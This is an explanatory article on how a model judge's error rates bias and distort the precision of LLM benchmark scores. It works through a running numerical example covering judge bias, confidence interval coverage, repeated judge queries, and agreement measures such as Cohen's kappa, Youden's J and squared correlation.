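# How a model judge's accuracy affects the precision of benchmark scores

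## What does a benchmark score mean when a model does the grading?

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that measures how well an AI model performs. The score is usually an average, either the share of correct answers or the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the model's answer to a rival's. A short program can check multiple-choice answers against a key, but an essay or a legal memo has no key, so a grader has to read it. That grader is now often another language model, called the *judge*. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

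People use model judges mainly to save money and time. Zheng and colleagues regarded human ratings as the gold standard but found them "exceptionally slow and costly" to collect. Older automatic metrics, which count how many words an answer shares with a reference text, worked badly on open-ended questions. A judge can grade thousands of answers to such questions and give reasons that a person can check. Demand has since grown, as developers now want to evaluate models continuously during training and fill large public leaderboards. Manual annotation is a poor fit for both, according to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026). Outside benchmarks, developers also use judges' verdicts as training rewards and to filter synthetic data.

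A model judge's cheap verdicts are useful only if their average is close to the score that people would have given. Many evaluators assume that it is. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it with rules of thumb. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, likewise says that evaluators commonly report raw judge outputs with no correction or confidence interval.

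### Two forms of judging

In the simpler form, the judge grades one answer at a time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* documents how this works in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. The judge receives the question, the answer and a criterion, such as that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France. The default instructions are to reason first, then end with a grade of C for correct or I for incorrect. Inspect extracts the last grade in the judge's output and reports the share of correct answers with a standard error.

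The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as a grader, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Luna grades 1,000 answers per model on HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, and 3,000 per model on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge.

In the other form, the judge sees two answers to the same task and picks the better one. On GDPval-AA, a set of 220 professional tasks, Artificial Analysis draws a judge from a panel of three models, and that judge ranks two submissions without knowing which models produced them. An Elo rating system, like those used in chess, then converts the wins and losses into ratings on a single scale. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that on questions with known answers, model rankings from such comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy.

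Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Grading answers singly avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it can miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results if the judge model changes. A reference solution can help a great deal with either method. In 20 trials on maths questions, their judge, GPT-4, passed a wrong answer as correct 14 times with the default prompt and 3 times when given a reference solution.

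Grading single answers and comparing two models are statistically the same problem, as long as every verdict is a yes or a no. For single grading, "yes" means that the answer is correct. For a comparison between models A and B, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses "yes" to mean that a human prefers A, so the share of comparisons with a "yes" is A's human win rate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and colleagues, 2024) adds safety tests, where "yes" means that a response is safe. Ties and partial credit need a somewhat more complex treatment. The examples below use correct answers, but everything in them also applies to win rates.

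### One hundred answers

Suppose a model has answered 100 questions, and both human raters and a judge have graded every answer.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans mark correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Humans mark incorrect | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

An answer's *human label* is the verdict human raters give it. Raters disagree, but for now we treat their label as the truth that the judge should reproduce. We also assume that the proportions in the table, which come from a hundred answers, hold for all the answers the model could give to questions of this kind. The *true score*, θ, is the share of all these possible answers that the raters would mark correct, which is 0.60. The *judged score*, p, is the share that the judge would accept, which is 0.66.

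Two numbers describe how the judge errs. *Sensitivity*, q1, is the chance that it accepts a truly correct answer: 54 out of 60, or 0.9. *Specificity*, q0, is the chance that it rejects a truly incorrect one: 28 out of 40, or 0.7. This judge is lenient, in that it lets through three wrong answers in ten and turns away only one right answer in ten. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge with these same error rates as their illustration. Together with the true score, the two rates fix the judged score:

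p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)·(1 − q0) = 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.66.

The gap between the two scores, p − θ, is the *judge bias*, here +0.06. The judge made 18 mistakes in the table, but the score is only 6 points too high because the 6 wrongful rejections cancel 6 of the 12 wrongful acceptances. A judge's error rate therefore does not determine how far it distorts an average, and researchers use several single-number measures of a judge's quality.

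The most familiar measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of answers on which the judge and the humans agree, which here is (54 + 28) / 100, or 82%. It is easy to understand, but it depends on the mix of right and wrong answers as well as on the judge. A judge that accepted every answer would not distinguish good answers from bad, yet it would agree with the raters on 60% of these answers, and on 90% of the answers from a model that is right nine times out of ten.

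*Youden's J*, a statistic from medical testing, avoids this problem. It is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6. It is also the difference between two acceptance rates: the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, a gap of 60 percentage points. The judge that accepts everything has a J of 0 on any set of answers, and a perfect judge has a J of 1. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) note in *Balanced Accuracy* that J can also be negative, in which case the judge is wrong so systematically that the evaluator would do better to flip its verdicts.

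The last measure is the *correlation* ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, with each yes counted as 1 and each no as 0. For a table of this shape it is

ρ = (54 × 28 − 12 × 6) / √(60 × 40 × 66 × 34) ≈ 0.62.

Its square, ρ², is about 0.385, which means the judge's verdicts can predict about 38.5% of the variation in the human labels, although the two agree 82% of the time. Unlike J, ρ² changes with the mix of correct and incorrect answers, even when sensitivity and specificity stay fixed.

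### Why perfect labels still leave error

A benchmark score would be uncertain even if people graded every answer, because the benchmark includes only some of the questions its creators could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this textbook idea to language model benchmarks by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. Another draw would have produced a slightly different score, even with the same model and flawless grading.

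If someone repeated the benchmark many times with fresh questions, the scores would scatter around some centre. Their *variance* is the average squared distance from that centre, and the *standard error* is the square root of the variance, which is on the same scale as the scores. If people grade 100 answers yes or no and the model's true score is 0.60, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.049. A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors, here almost 10 percentage points, on either side of the observed score. Over many repetitions, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the centre of the scatter. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many answers.

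Benchmark scores vary partly because of which questions are chosen and partly because the model may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Miller works through an example where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. The choice of questions then accounts for a third of the variance, and the model's inconsistency for the rest. Asking each question many times removes the variance from inconsistency but not from the choice of questions.

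Whether the first part matters depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they have to allow for the selection of questions, and two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The true score θ defined above is a generalized accuracy. That seems the right target for most leaderboard readers, who care about the model's ability rather than those particular questions.

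The simple formula also makes assumptions that real benchmarks often break. It assumes that the questions are independent, but DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage. Miller found that allowing for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large. The formula also assumes a reasonably big sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against intervals of this type below a few hundred data points. Some judged benchmarks are smaller than that. For example, GDP.pdf, on which a model grades answers about long documents, has 100 tasks.

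The assumption that the sample is drawn at random matters most, because a larger sample does not correct for non-random selection. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) tested this on conversations in which users had graded the responses themselves, so the labels were not in doubt. When the selection of conversations was skewed, the average stayed biased as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the correct value much less than 95% of the time.

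### What the judge adds

When a model judge does the grading, the average of its verdicts, reported without correction, is the *naive estimate*. On 100 answers its standard error is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 100), or about 0.047, much the same as for human grading. But the naive estimate's scatter is centred on 0.66, while the true score is 0.60. The distance between the centre of an estimate's scatter and the value it is meant to estimate is called *bias*. The standard error doesn't measure bias, so a confidence interval around the naive estimate is an interval for the judged score p rather than the true score.

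The *mean squared error* combines both kinds of error. It is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, and it equals the squared bias plus the variance. For the judge on 100 answers, that is 0.06² + 0.0022, or about 0.0058. Its square root gives a typical error of 7.6 points. Human grading of the same answers has no bias and a typical error of 4.9 points. The judge's advantage is that it can easily grade more than 100 answers, though this would reduce only the variance, not the bias.

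A common way out is to let the judge grade everything and have people label a small part of it. The small part alone gives a noisy score and the large part alone gives a biased one, and, as Chen and colleagues put the problem, the question is how to combine them. From here on, N is the number of answers the judge has scored, and m is the number of those that also have a human label. A benchmark might have N = 10,000 and m = 200. Anyone who goes on to read the papers should watch the letters, which change from one to the next:

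| Quantity | Here | Lee and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Dorner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers the judge has scored | N | n + m | N | N + n |
| Those that also have a human label | m | m | m | n |
| Those with a judge's verdict only | N − m | n | n | N |
| True score | θ | θ | θ | b |
| Sensitivity | q1 | q1 | q1 | p |

The m doubly graded answers form the *calibration set*. Here, "calibration" means measuring the judge's errors by using human labels to count how often the judge accepted good answers and rejected bad ones. In machine learning, the word more often concerns stated probabilities. Some judges give a probability that an answer is correct instead of a yes or no. Such a judge is well calibrated if raters accept 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80%, and likewise for every other probability. Collot and colleagues point out that this second kind of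 calibration matters when an evaluator averages the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts, which is less common.

A judge can meet the second standard perfectly and still be useless. If it assigned a probability of 60% to every answer in the table, its probabilities would match the frequencies and its average would be exactly right. But it would not distinguish any answer from any other, and it would still report 0.60 for a model with a true score of 0.80. Below, "calibration" on its own means measuring the judge's error rates against human labels.

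## What happens to the error as more answers are judged?

The judge in the running example scores a model 6 points too high, but the same judge would misjudge another model by a different amount. Multiplying out the formula for the judged score and collecting the terms in θ gives a straight line:

p = Jθ + (1 − q0).

The line starts at 1 − q0, here 0.3, because the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and would give that score to a model that got everything wrong. Its slope is J, here 0.6, so ten extra points of true score add only six points of judged score. Subtracting θ leaves the judge bias:

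p − θ = (1 − q0) − (2 − q0 − q1)θ.

The factor in front of θ is the sum of the judge's two error rates, 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The bias is therefore 0.3 − 0.4θ, which is +22 points for a model with a true score of 0.20, +6 points at 0.60 and −6 points at 0.90. It is zero where

θ = (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

At a true score of 75%, the judge wrongly accepts 0.25 × 0.3 = 7.5% of all answers and wrongly rejects 0.75 × 0.1 = 7.5%, so the mistakes cancel. Weaker models get judged scores that are too high because they give more wrong answers that the judge can accept, while stronger models get scores that are too low because they give more right answers that it can reject. Lee and colleagues derive the same threshold and note that only a perfect judge is unbiased at every true score.

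They also looked for the bias in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the uncorrected win rates of all six models they examined, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, differed noticeably from the human ones.

### The point where more answers stop helping

As with the 100 answers above, the mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias; the cross term drops out because the naive estimate is on average exactly p. For N independent answers this gives

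mean squared error = p(1 − p)/N + (p − θ)².

Only the first term contains N. In the running example it is 0.2244/N, while the second stays at 0.0036 however many answers the judge grades. The two are equal at

N = p(1 − p)/(p − θ)² = 0.2244 / 0.0036 ≈ 62.

Past 62 answers, most of the error is bias. That is a very small benchmark, and a judge can grade 62 answers in minutes.

With unlimited judged answers the typical error is still 6 points. People grading m answers themselves would have a mean squared error of θ(1 − θ)/m, which falls to 0.0036 at

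m = θ(1 − θ)/(p − θ)² = 0.24 / 0.0036 ≈ 67.

So an unlimited number of this judge's verdicts, used without correction, gives an estimate about as accurate as one from 67 human labels. An evaluator who already has 100 human labels would get a more accurate estimate by averaging those and ignoring the judge's score. Using the labels to correct the judge is usually better than either. Survey statisticians make the same kind of comparison. *Missing data as data* defines the *effective sample size* of a large but skewed dataset as the size of the simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error.

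Even for one judge, the number of human labels that its verdicts can replace varies greatly with the true score. For a model with a true score of 0.30, the bias is 18 points, and unlimited verdicts give an estimate only as accurate as one from 6 or 7 human labels. At 0.90, they match 25 labels. At exactly 0.75 there is no bias, so enough verdicts can match any number of human labels, but an evaluator can't count on this because the true score is what the benchmark is meant to measure.

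A better judge raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it. A judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would give the model in the running example a score of 0.59, which is one point too low. Beyond about 2,400 answers, this bias is larger than the random error, and even unlimited verdicts would give a score only about as accurate as one from 2,400 human labels. That is probably accurate enough for many purposes, though some benchmarks contain more answers than that.

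### Why the narrower interval is the worse one

A 95% confidence interval around the naive estimate is only as wide as the random error requires. How often it contains the true score depends on the ratio of the bias to the standard error. If b is that ratio, ignoring its sign, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, then the chance is approximately

Φ(1.96 − b) − Φ(−1.96 − b).

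With no bias this comes to 95%. As N grows the standard error shrinks, b rises, and the chance falls towards zero. For the running example:

| Judged answers (N) | Standard error | Typical total error | Worth in human labels | Chance that the 95% interval contains 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 points | 7.6 points | 41 | about 75% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 6.2 points | 63 | about 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 6.0 points | 66 | about 0% |

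Going from 100 to 10,000 answers cuts the standard error by a factor of ten but the total error by only about a fifth. Meanwhile, the interval goes from containing the true score most of the time to almost never containing it. At roughly 240 answers, it misses the true score half the time. Even for the judge with 0.95 for both rates, the chance that the interval contains the true score falls from about 90% at 1,000 answers to 47% at 10,000.

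With 100 answers, a typical interval runs from 0.57 to 0.75, which is wide but includes the correct value of 0.60. With 10,000 answers, it runs from 0.65 to 0.67 and excludes the correct value. The extra answers make the estimate of the judge's score more precise, but they don't remove the difference between that score and the one humans would give. A reader who treats the two scores as the same will therefore be confident in a wrong value.

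The verdicts alone don't reveal the judge's error. A judged score of 0.66 could come from this lenient judge and a model with a true score of 0.60, from a stricter judge (sensitivity 0.84, specificity 0.88) and a model with a true score of 0.75, or from a perfect judge and a model with a true score of 0.66. Even ten million verdicts would look the same in all three cases. Telling them apart requires human labels or some other outside knowledge of the judge's error rates.

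Lee and colleagues simulated this with the running example's judge. They took 21 true scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, generated 1,000 test items for each, and repeated the process 10,000 times. The naive intervals had near-zero coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true score) at all but a few true scores. The formula above predicts these exceptions, with coverage above 5% only at the five true scores from 0.65 to 0.85, where the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. Because the simulation uses known error rates and independent items, it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't measure how biased real judges are.

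In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three model judges grade 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches with five versions of the prompt. Naive 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt had reasonable coverage at 100 matches, but coverage fell to 78% at 2,000 matches. The target was the average over all the judges and prompts, not the human votes. The drop therefore reflects only how far one setup differs from the others, and a bias shared by all the judges would not affect it.

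The same decline appears in rankings built from pairwise comparisons. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) simulated 500 datasets for each of several set-ups in which some judges were more reliable than others. The intervals from a standard ranking model that treats all judges alike missed the true scores more often as the number of comparisons grew.

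Outside AI, this is called the *Big Data Paradox*. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccine uptake in India with the official records. The larger survey had a median sample of 25,000 and was off by 37% on average, while the smaller one had 2,700 respondents and was off by 14%. Those errors came from who answered the survey rather than from a judge's grading, but in both cases a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong number.

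Moving the judge from a fixed test set to live users doesn't help either. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) notes that the distortion is the same when a judge scores real traffic during an A/B test, because it comes from the judge's behavior rather than the source of the answers.

### Asking the judge again

A judge may also accept an answer on one query and reject the same answer on the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. A judged score therefore varies with the choice of questions, the tested model's answers, and the judge's verdicts. When each question gets one answer and each answer gets one verdict, the term p(1 − p)/N already includes all three sources of randomness.

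They come apart when an evaluator repeats some of the steps. With T questions, k answers to each question and r verdicts on each answer, the mean squared error becomes

V(questions)/T + V(answers)/(Tk) + V(judge)/(Tkr) + (p − θ)²,

where each V is the variance that one source contributes to a single verdict. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, derive a formula of the same structure for panels of different judges, and stress that systematic bias "does not average away". The divisors show what each kind of repetition can do:

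| Source of error | More questions | More answers per question | More verdicts per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | shrinks | stays | stays |
| Variation in the model's answers | shrinks | shrinks | stays |
| Variation in the judge's verdicts | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks |
| Judge bias | stays | stays | stays |

Querying the judge repeatedly about the same answer therefore reduces one part of the random error. In the running example, suppose that two verdicts on the same answer differ 10% of the time. The judge's inconsistency then accounts for 0.05 of the 0.2244 variance in a single verdict. Querying the judge an unlimited number of times about each of 1,000 answers would remove that 0.05, lowering the standard error from 1.5 to 1.3 points and the total error from 6.18 to 6.14 points. The interval would become narrower but keep the same centre, so its chance of containing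 the true score would fall from 2% to about 0.5%.

#### How inconsistent are judges?

The inconsistency can be large for individual verdicts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts disagreed with the judge's own majority verdict on the same task. This rate varied widely across tasks, with a median of only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and a maximum of 56%. It took 11 repeats for a majority vote to match the 50-query majority with 95% probability.

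These figures probably overstate the problem for most benchmarks. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which give a judge little basis for preferring one answer. He also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of the flips reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, are also old.

Most of this noise cancels out in an average over many answers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini judge 200 instances per task ten times. The resulting 95% intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, whereas 200 human-graded answers with a true score of 0.60 give an interval about 0.14 wide, just from the choice of questions. Judge noise can still matter, because the repeat-query intervals were about as wide as the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking.

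In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores vary because of the judge and because of the tested model. They had three AI products each answer 120 questions about office documents three times, and a panel of three judges graded each set of answers three times. Regrading the same answers moved a product's score by a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points, while collecting new answers moved it by 0.25 to 0.45 points. They conclude that money is better spent on new answers than on new verdicts. They also call the panel's majority verdict a stable measurement, which is true, but a stable verdict could still repeat the same mistake every time.

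#### Where to spend the queries

Collecting more answers to the same questions also reduces the variance only up to a limit. In Miller's example, the choice of questions accounts for a third of the total variance, so more answers can't cut the total by more than two thirds. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut it by a third, four by a half, and six by five ninths.

How much of the error comes from each source depends on the benchmark and the comparison. Zhu and colleagues had five judges grade three models on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. Differences between questions contributed roughly four to eight times as much variance to a single score as differences between repeated answers. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that the models' own randomness usually contributed more variance than the choice of questions.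 The findings are compatible because Wang studied the gap between two models on the same questions, where much of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

For a single model's average score, the best use of a fixed number of judge queries is to judge answers to new questions, if more are available, because each new question reduces all three random parts of the error. Judging the same answer repeatedly makes sense when questions or answers are scarce, for example when an AI agent takes hours to produce each answer.

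Evaluators who query the judge repeatedly about the same answer need to avoid counting each verdict as new data. Ten verdicts on each of 100 answers make 1,000 verdicts, for which the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.5 points. If the judge contradicts itself 10% of the time, the correct figure is about 4.2 points, because there are still only 100 answers. Evaluators can correct this by averaging the verdicts for each question first and computing the standard error from those averages. Intervals based only on reruns can also be too narrow. The intervals on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, reflect repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and Messing advises readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

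Repeat queries are more useful when the evaluator needs a reliable score for every answer, say to select training data. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, AISTATS 2026) shows how to divide a fixed number of queries among many answers. A judge may give a simple factual answer the same rating every time but give an essay different ratings, so dividing the queries equally wastes some on the easy cases. The paper's rule is to query next the answer with the largest ratio of rating variance to queries so far, which gives each answer a share of the queries proportional to its variance. Since the variances aren't known in advance, the practical version first queries every answer equally often to estimate them, then applies the rule using a cautious upper estimate of each variance.

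The paper tests the adaptive rule on 1,000 answers that two small judges, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, had each rated 30 times for helpfulness, correctness, complexity and verbosity. It measures the largest error among the 1,000 scores. When GPT-4.1 nano rated helpfulness, dividing the queries equally among the answers gave a largest error of 0.41 points after 50,000 queries and 0.29 after 100,000. The adaptive rule reached 0.27 after 50,000. The paper says the rule needs about half as many queries as an equal split, which is slightly generous. With half the queries, the rule matched or beat the equal split in four of the eight combinations of judge and attribute, and did somewhat worse in the other four. With the same number of queries, it did better in all eight. The improvement also depends on tuning, since a poor choice of one parameter almost eliminated it at 50,000 queries.

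Saha and colleagues assume that each rating equals the answer's true quality plus noise that averages to zero. The experiment therefore uses the judge's own long-run average as the "true" score, and an error of zero means that the estimate matches that average. The paper does show that the scores correlate better with human ratings as queries accumulate, as expected when noise falls. But correlation ignores a constant offset, so a judge that rated every answer one point too high would correlate just as well.

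#### Averages, majority votes and temperature

The bias stays the same only if the evaluator averages the repeated verdicts. Taking a majority vote changes the score. If the judge accepts a particular wrong answer 70% of the time, averaging counts it as 0.7 and a majority vote counts it as 1. A wrong answer that it accepts 30% of the time goes from 0.3 to 0. Voting is therefore equivalent to using a more consistent judge with its own sensitivity and specificity, and its bias may be larger or smaller.

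Setting the judge's *temperature*, the parameter that controls randomness in its output, to zero has much the same effect. Yagubyan found that this made verdicts more consistent, but not perfectly so. Miller warns against doing this to the model being tested, and the same arithmetic applies to the judge. If a set of answers has chances of acceptance spread evenly between one third and one, the average verdict is 0.67. At zero temperature, the judge always gives its more likely verdict, which is acceptance for three quarters of these answers, so the score rises to 0.75 even though neither the answers nor the judge model has changed.

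## Which measure of agreement with humans predicts precision?

A judge's bias can't be measured from its verdicts alone, so evaluators often have people label a sample of answers, compute a single figure for how well the judge agrees with them, and trust the judge if that figure is high. None of the usual measures of agreement puts a tight limit on the bias. The squared correlation ρ² is the measure that predicts how precise the score will be once the evaluator has used the labels to correct the bias.

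### What an agreement rate leaves open

The judge bias is the share of answers the judge wrongly accepts minus the share it wrongly rejects. The disagreement rate is the sum of the same two shares. If the agreement rate is r, the bias must therefore lie between −(1 − r) and 1 − r. Dorner and colleagues prove that it can reach the upper limit if the model gives enough wrong answers for the judge to accept, and the lower limit if it gives enough right answers for the judge to reject. The judge in the running example has an agreement rate of 82% and a bias of only +6 points because its mistakes partly cancel. With the same agreement rate, the bias would be +18 points if all 18 of its mistakes per 100 answers were acceptances, and −18 points if all were rejections.

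Rankings are even less reliable, because the judge could overrate one model and underrate another. The order is guaranteed to be right only if the two true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), where r is the agreement rate. At 82% agreement, that is 36 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so Dorner and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing their order would require an agreement rate above 99% for every model.

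They also show that any agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100% is compatible with a ρ² of zero. Suppose a model has a true score of 0.90, and a judge accepts 90% of its answers at random. The judge and the raters both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%, as in the running example. The bias is zero too. But this judge would also give 0.90 to a model with a true score of 0.50. The evaluator doesn't know that the bias is zero, and estimating it from human labels is as hard as estimating the model's score directly from those labels. If the true score were 0.995 and the judge accepted 99.5% of answers at random, the judge and the raters would agree 99% of the time.

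These four judges all have an agreement rate of 82%:

| Judge | True score | Judged score | Judge bias | J | ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.60 | 0.66 | +6 points | 0.60 | 0.385 |
| Only wrongful acceptances | 0.60 | 0.78 | +18 points | 0.55 | 0.423 |
| Only wrongful rejections | 0.60 | 0.42 | −18 points | 0.70 | 0.483 |
| Accepts 90% at random | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two most biased judges have the highest ρ². This can happen because an evaluator with human labels can estimate a consistent bias and subtract it, whereas mistakes in both directions make good and bad answers harder to tell apart.

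### Why ρ² predicts the precision

After a correction, the remaining uncertainty comes mainly from the part of the human labels that the judge's verdicts can't predict. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts on randomly chosen answers, no unbiased correction can reduce the variance below 1 − ρ² times the variance from the human labels alone. In the running example, 1 − ρ² is 61.5%.

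The formula for ρ² follows from the quantities already defined. The covariance of two yes-or-no verdicts is the chance that both are yes minus the product of their separate chances, which here is θq1 − θp. Because p is a weighted average of the two acceptance rates, q1 and 1 − q0, the difference q1 − p equals (1 − θ)J. The covariance is therefore θ(1 − θ)J. Squaring it and dividing by the two variances, θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p), gives

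ρ² = θ(1 − θ)J² / (p(1 − p)) = 0.24 × 0.36 / 0.2244 ≈ 0.385.

The true score θ appears in this formula both directly and through p, so the same judge has a different ρ² for each model it grades. With sensitivity fixed at 0.9 and specificity at 0.7:

| True score of the model | Agreement rate | Judge bias | ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 74% | +22 points | 0.236 |
| 0.40 | 78% | +14 points | 0.348 |
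| 0.60 | 82% | +6 points | 0.385 |
| 0.80 | 86% | −2 points | 0.336 |
| 0.90 | 88% | −6 points | 0.241 |
| 0.95 | 89% | −8 points | 0.151 |

As the evaluated model improves, the agreement rate keeps rising, but ρ² peaks near a true score of 0.60 and then falls. When a model is right 95% of the time, so few of its answers are wrong that nearly three quarters of the judge's rejections are right answers it misgraded. An evaluator who measures ρ² on an average model and applies it to a much stronger one will overestimate the precision of the stronger model's score.

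### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

*Cohen's kappa* (κ) is the usual way to correct for agreement that arises by chance. If e is the agreement expected from two raters who accept answers independently at these rates, then κ = (r − e)/(1 − e). In the running example, e is 0.60 × 0.66 + 0.40 × 0.34 = 0.532, so κ is 0.615. The judge that accepts at random gets a κ of zero.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared κ with raw agreement for 21 judges from nine providers. On MT-Bench, κ was 34 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 85% and a κ of 0.51. Correcting for chance explains less than half of that gap, because 85% agreement on evenly split two-way choices would give a κ of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which raw agreement leaves out and κ appears to include.

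Norman and colleagues also found that a judge's rank depends on the test. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by κ on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness rather than preference. A judge that agrees with itself can also still be biased. Two judges gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, but one of them, Qwen 3 8B, chose the answer in one position 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

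Does κ limit the bias? For yes-or-no verdicts, some algebra turns its definition into

κ = 2 × covariance / (θ(1 − θ) + p(1 − p) + (p − θ)²).

The bias p − θ lowers κ only through its square. In the running example, the squared bias is 0.0036 and the variances add up to 0.4644, so removing the bias would raise κ only from 0.615 to 0.620. The formula also shows that κ² can't exceed ρ², so a high κ guarantees a reasonably high ρ², which a high agreement rate alone doesn't. But the evaluator can compute ρ² directly from the same labels.

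Ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5, need other measures. *Quadratic-weighted kappa* penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or random noise. Its absolute-agreement form counts a constant offset as disagreement. With average ratings in place of θ and p, the formula above holds exactly for weighted kappa and very nearly for the ICC in large samples, so both have the same weakness. A judge that matches the human ratings except for adding 0.3 standard deviations to each has an ICC of 0.96, but with 1,000 answers its average would be more than nine standard errors from the human average.

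Even an evaluator who somehow knew that the true score was 0.60 could not pin down the bias from any of these measures. Taking each at its value in the running example, the bias could lie anywhere in these ranges:

| Measure | Value | Possible judge bias |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 82% | −18 to +18 points |
| Cohen's κ | 0.615 | −20 to +17 points |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | −24 to +16 points |
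| ρ² | 0.385 | −23 to +20 points |

To find the bias, the evaluator has to compare the judge's average with the human average on the labelled answers.

### The case for Youden's J

Collot and colleagues argue that evaluators should choose judges by J, or by *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The two measures rank judges identically, because balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, or 0.8 in the running example. The main reason they give is that evaluators mostly want to compare models, and J is the fraction of a true difference between models that appears in the judged scores. J also doesn't depend on the mix of good and bad answers or on which outcome the evaluator labels "yes".

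One of their examples has 1,000 answers, of which 8.3% break a rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the acceptable answers, while judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has the higher agreement rate, 90% against 85%, because most of the answers are acceptable. But A has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49.

They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each meant to find the judge that would rank five models most accurately. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for the agreement rate and 62% for F1, a popular measure that ignores correctly cleared answers. The simulation drew the judges' error rates evenly from zero to one, so many of the judges were very inaccurate, and real choices among decent judges may be closer. It also assumed that each judge had the same error rates for every model, which Collot and colleagues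 acknowledge would not hold for a judge that favours models related to it.

J omits the noise in the judge's verdicts, so a judge with a higher J can give a less precise corrected score. In another example from Collot and colleagues, 200 of 1,000 answers are violations. Judge A catches 50 of them and raises 20 false alarms, while judge B catches 40 and raises none. J is higher for A (0.225 versus 0.20), and Collot and colleagues call A the better judge. But ρ² is higher for B (0.167 versus 0.124), so B would give the more precise corrected score.

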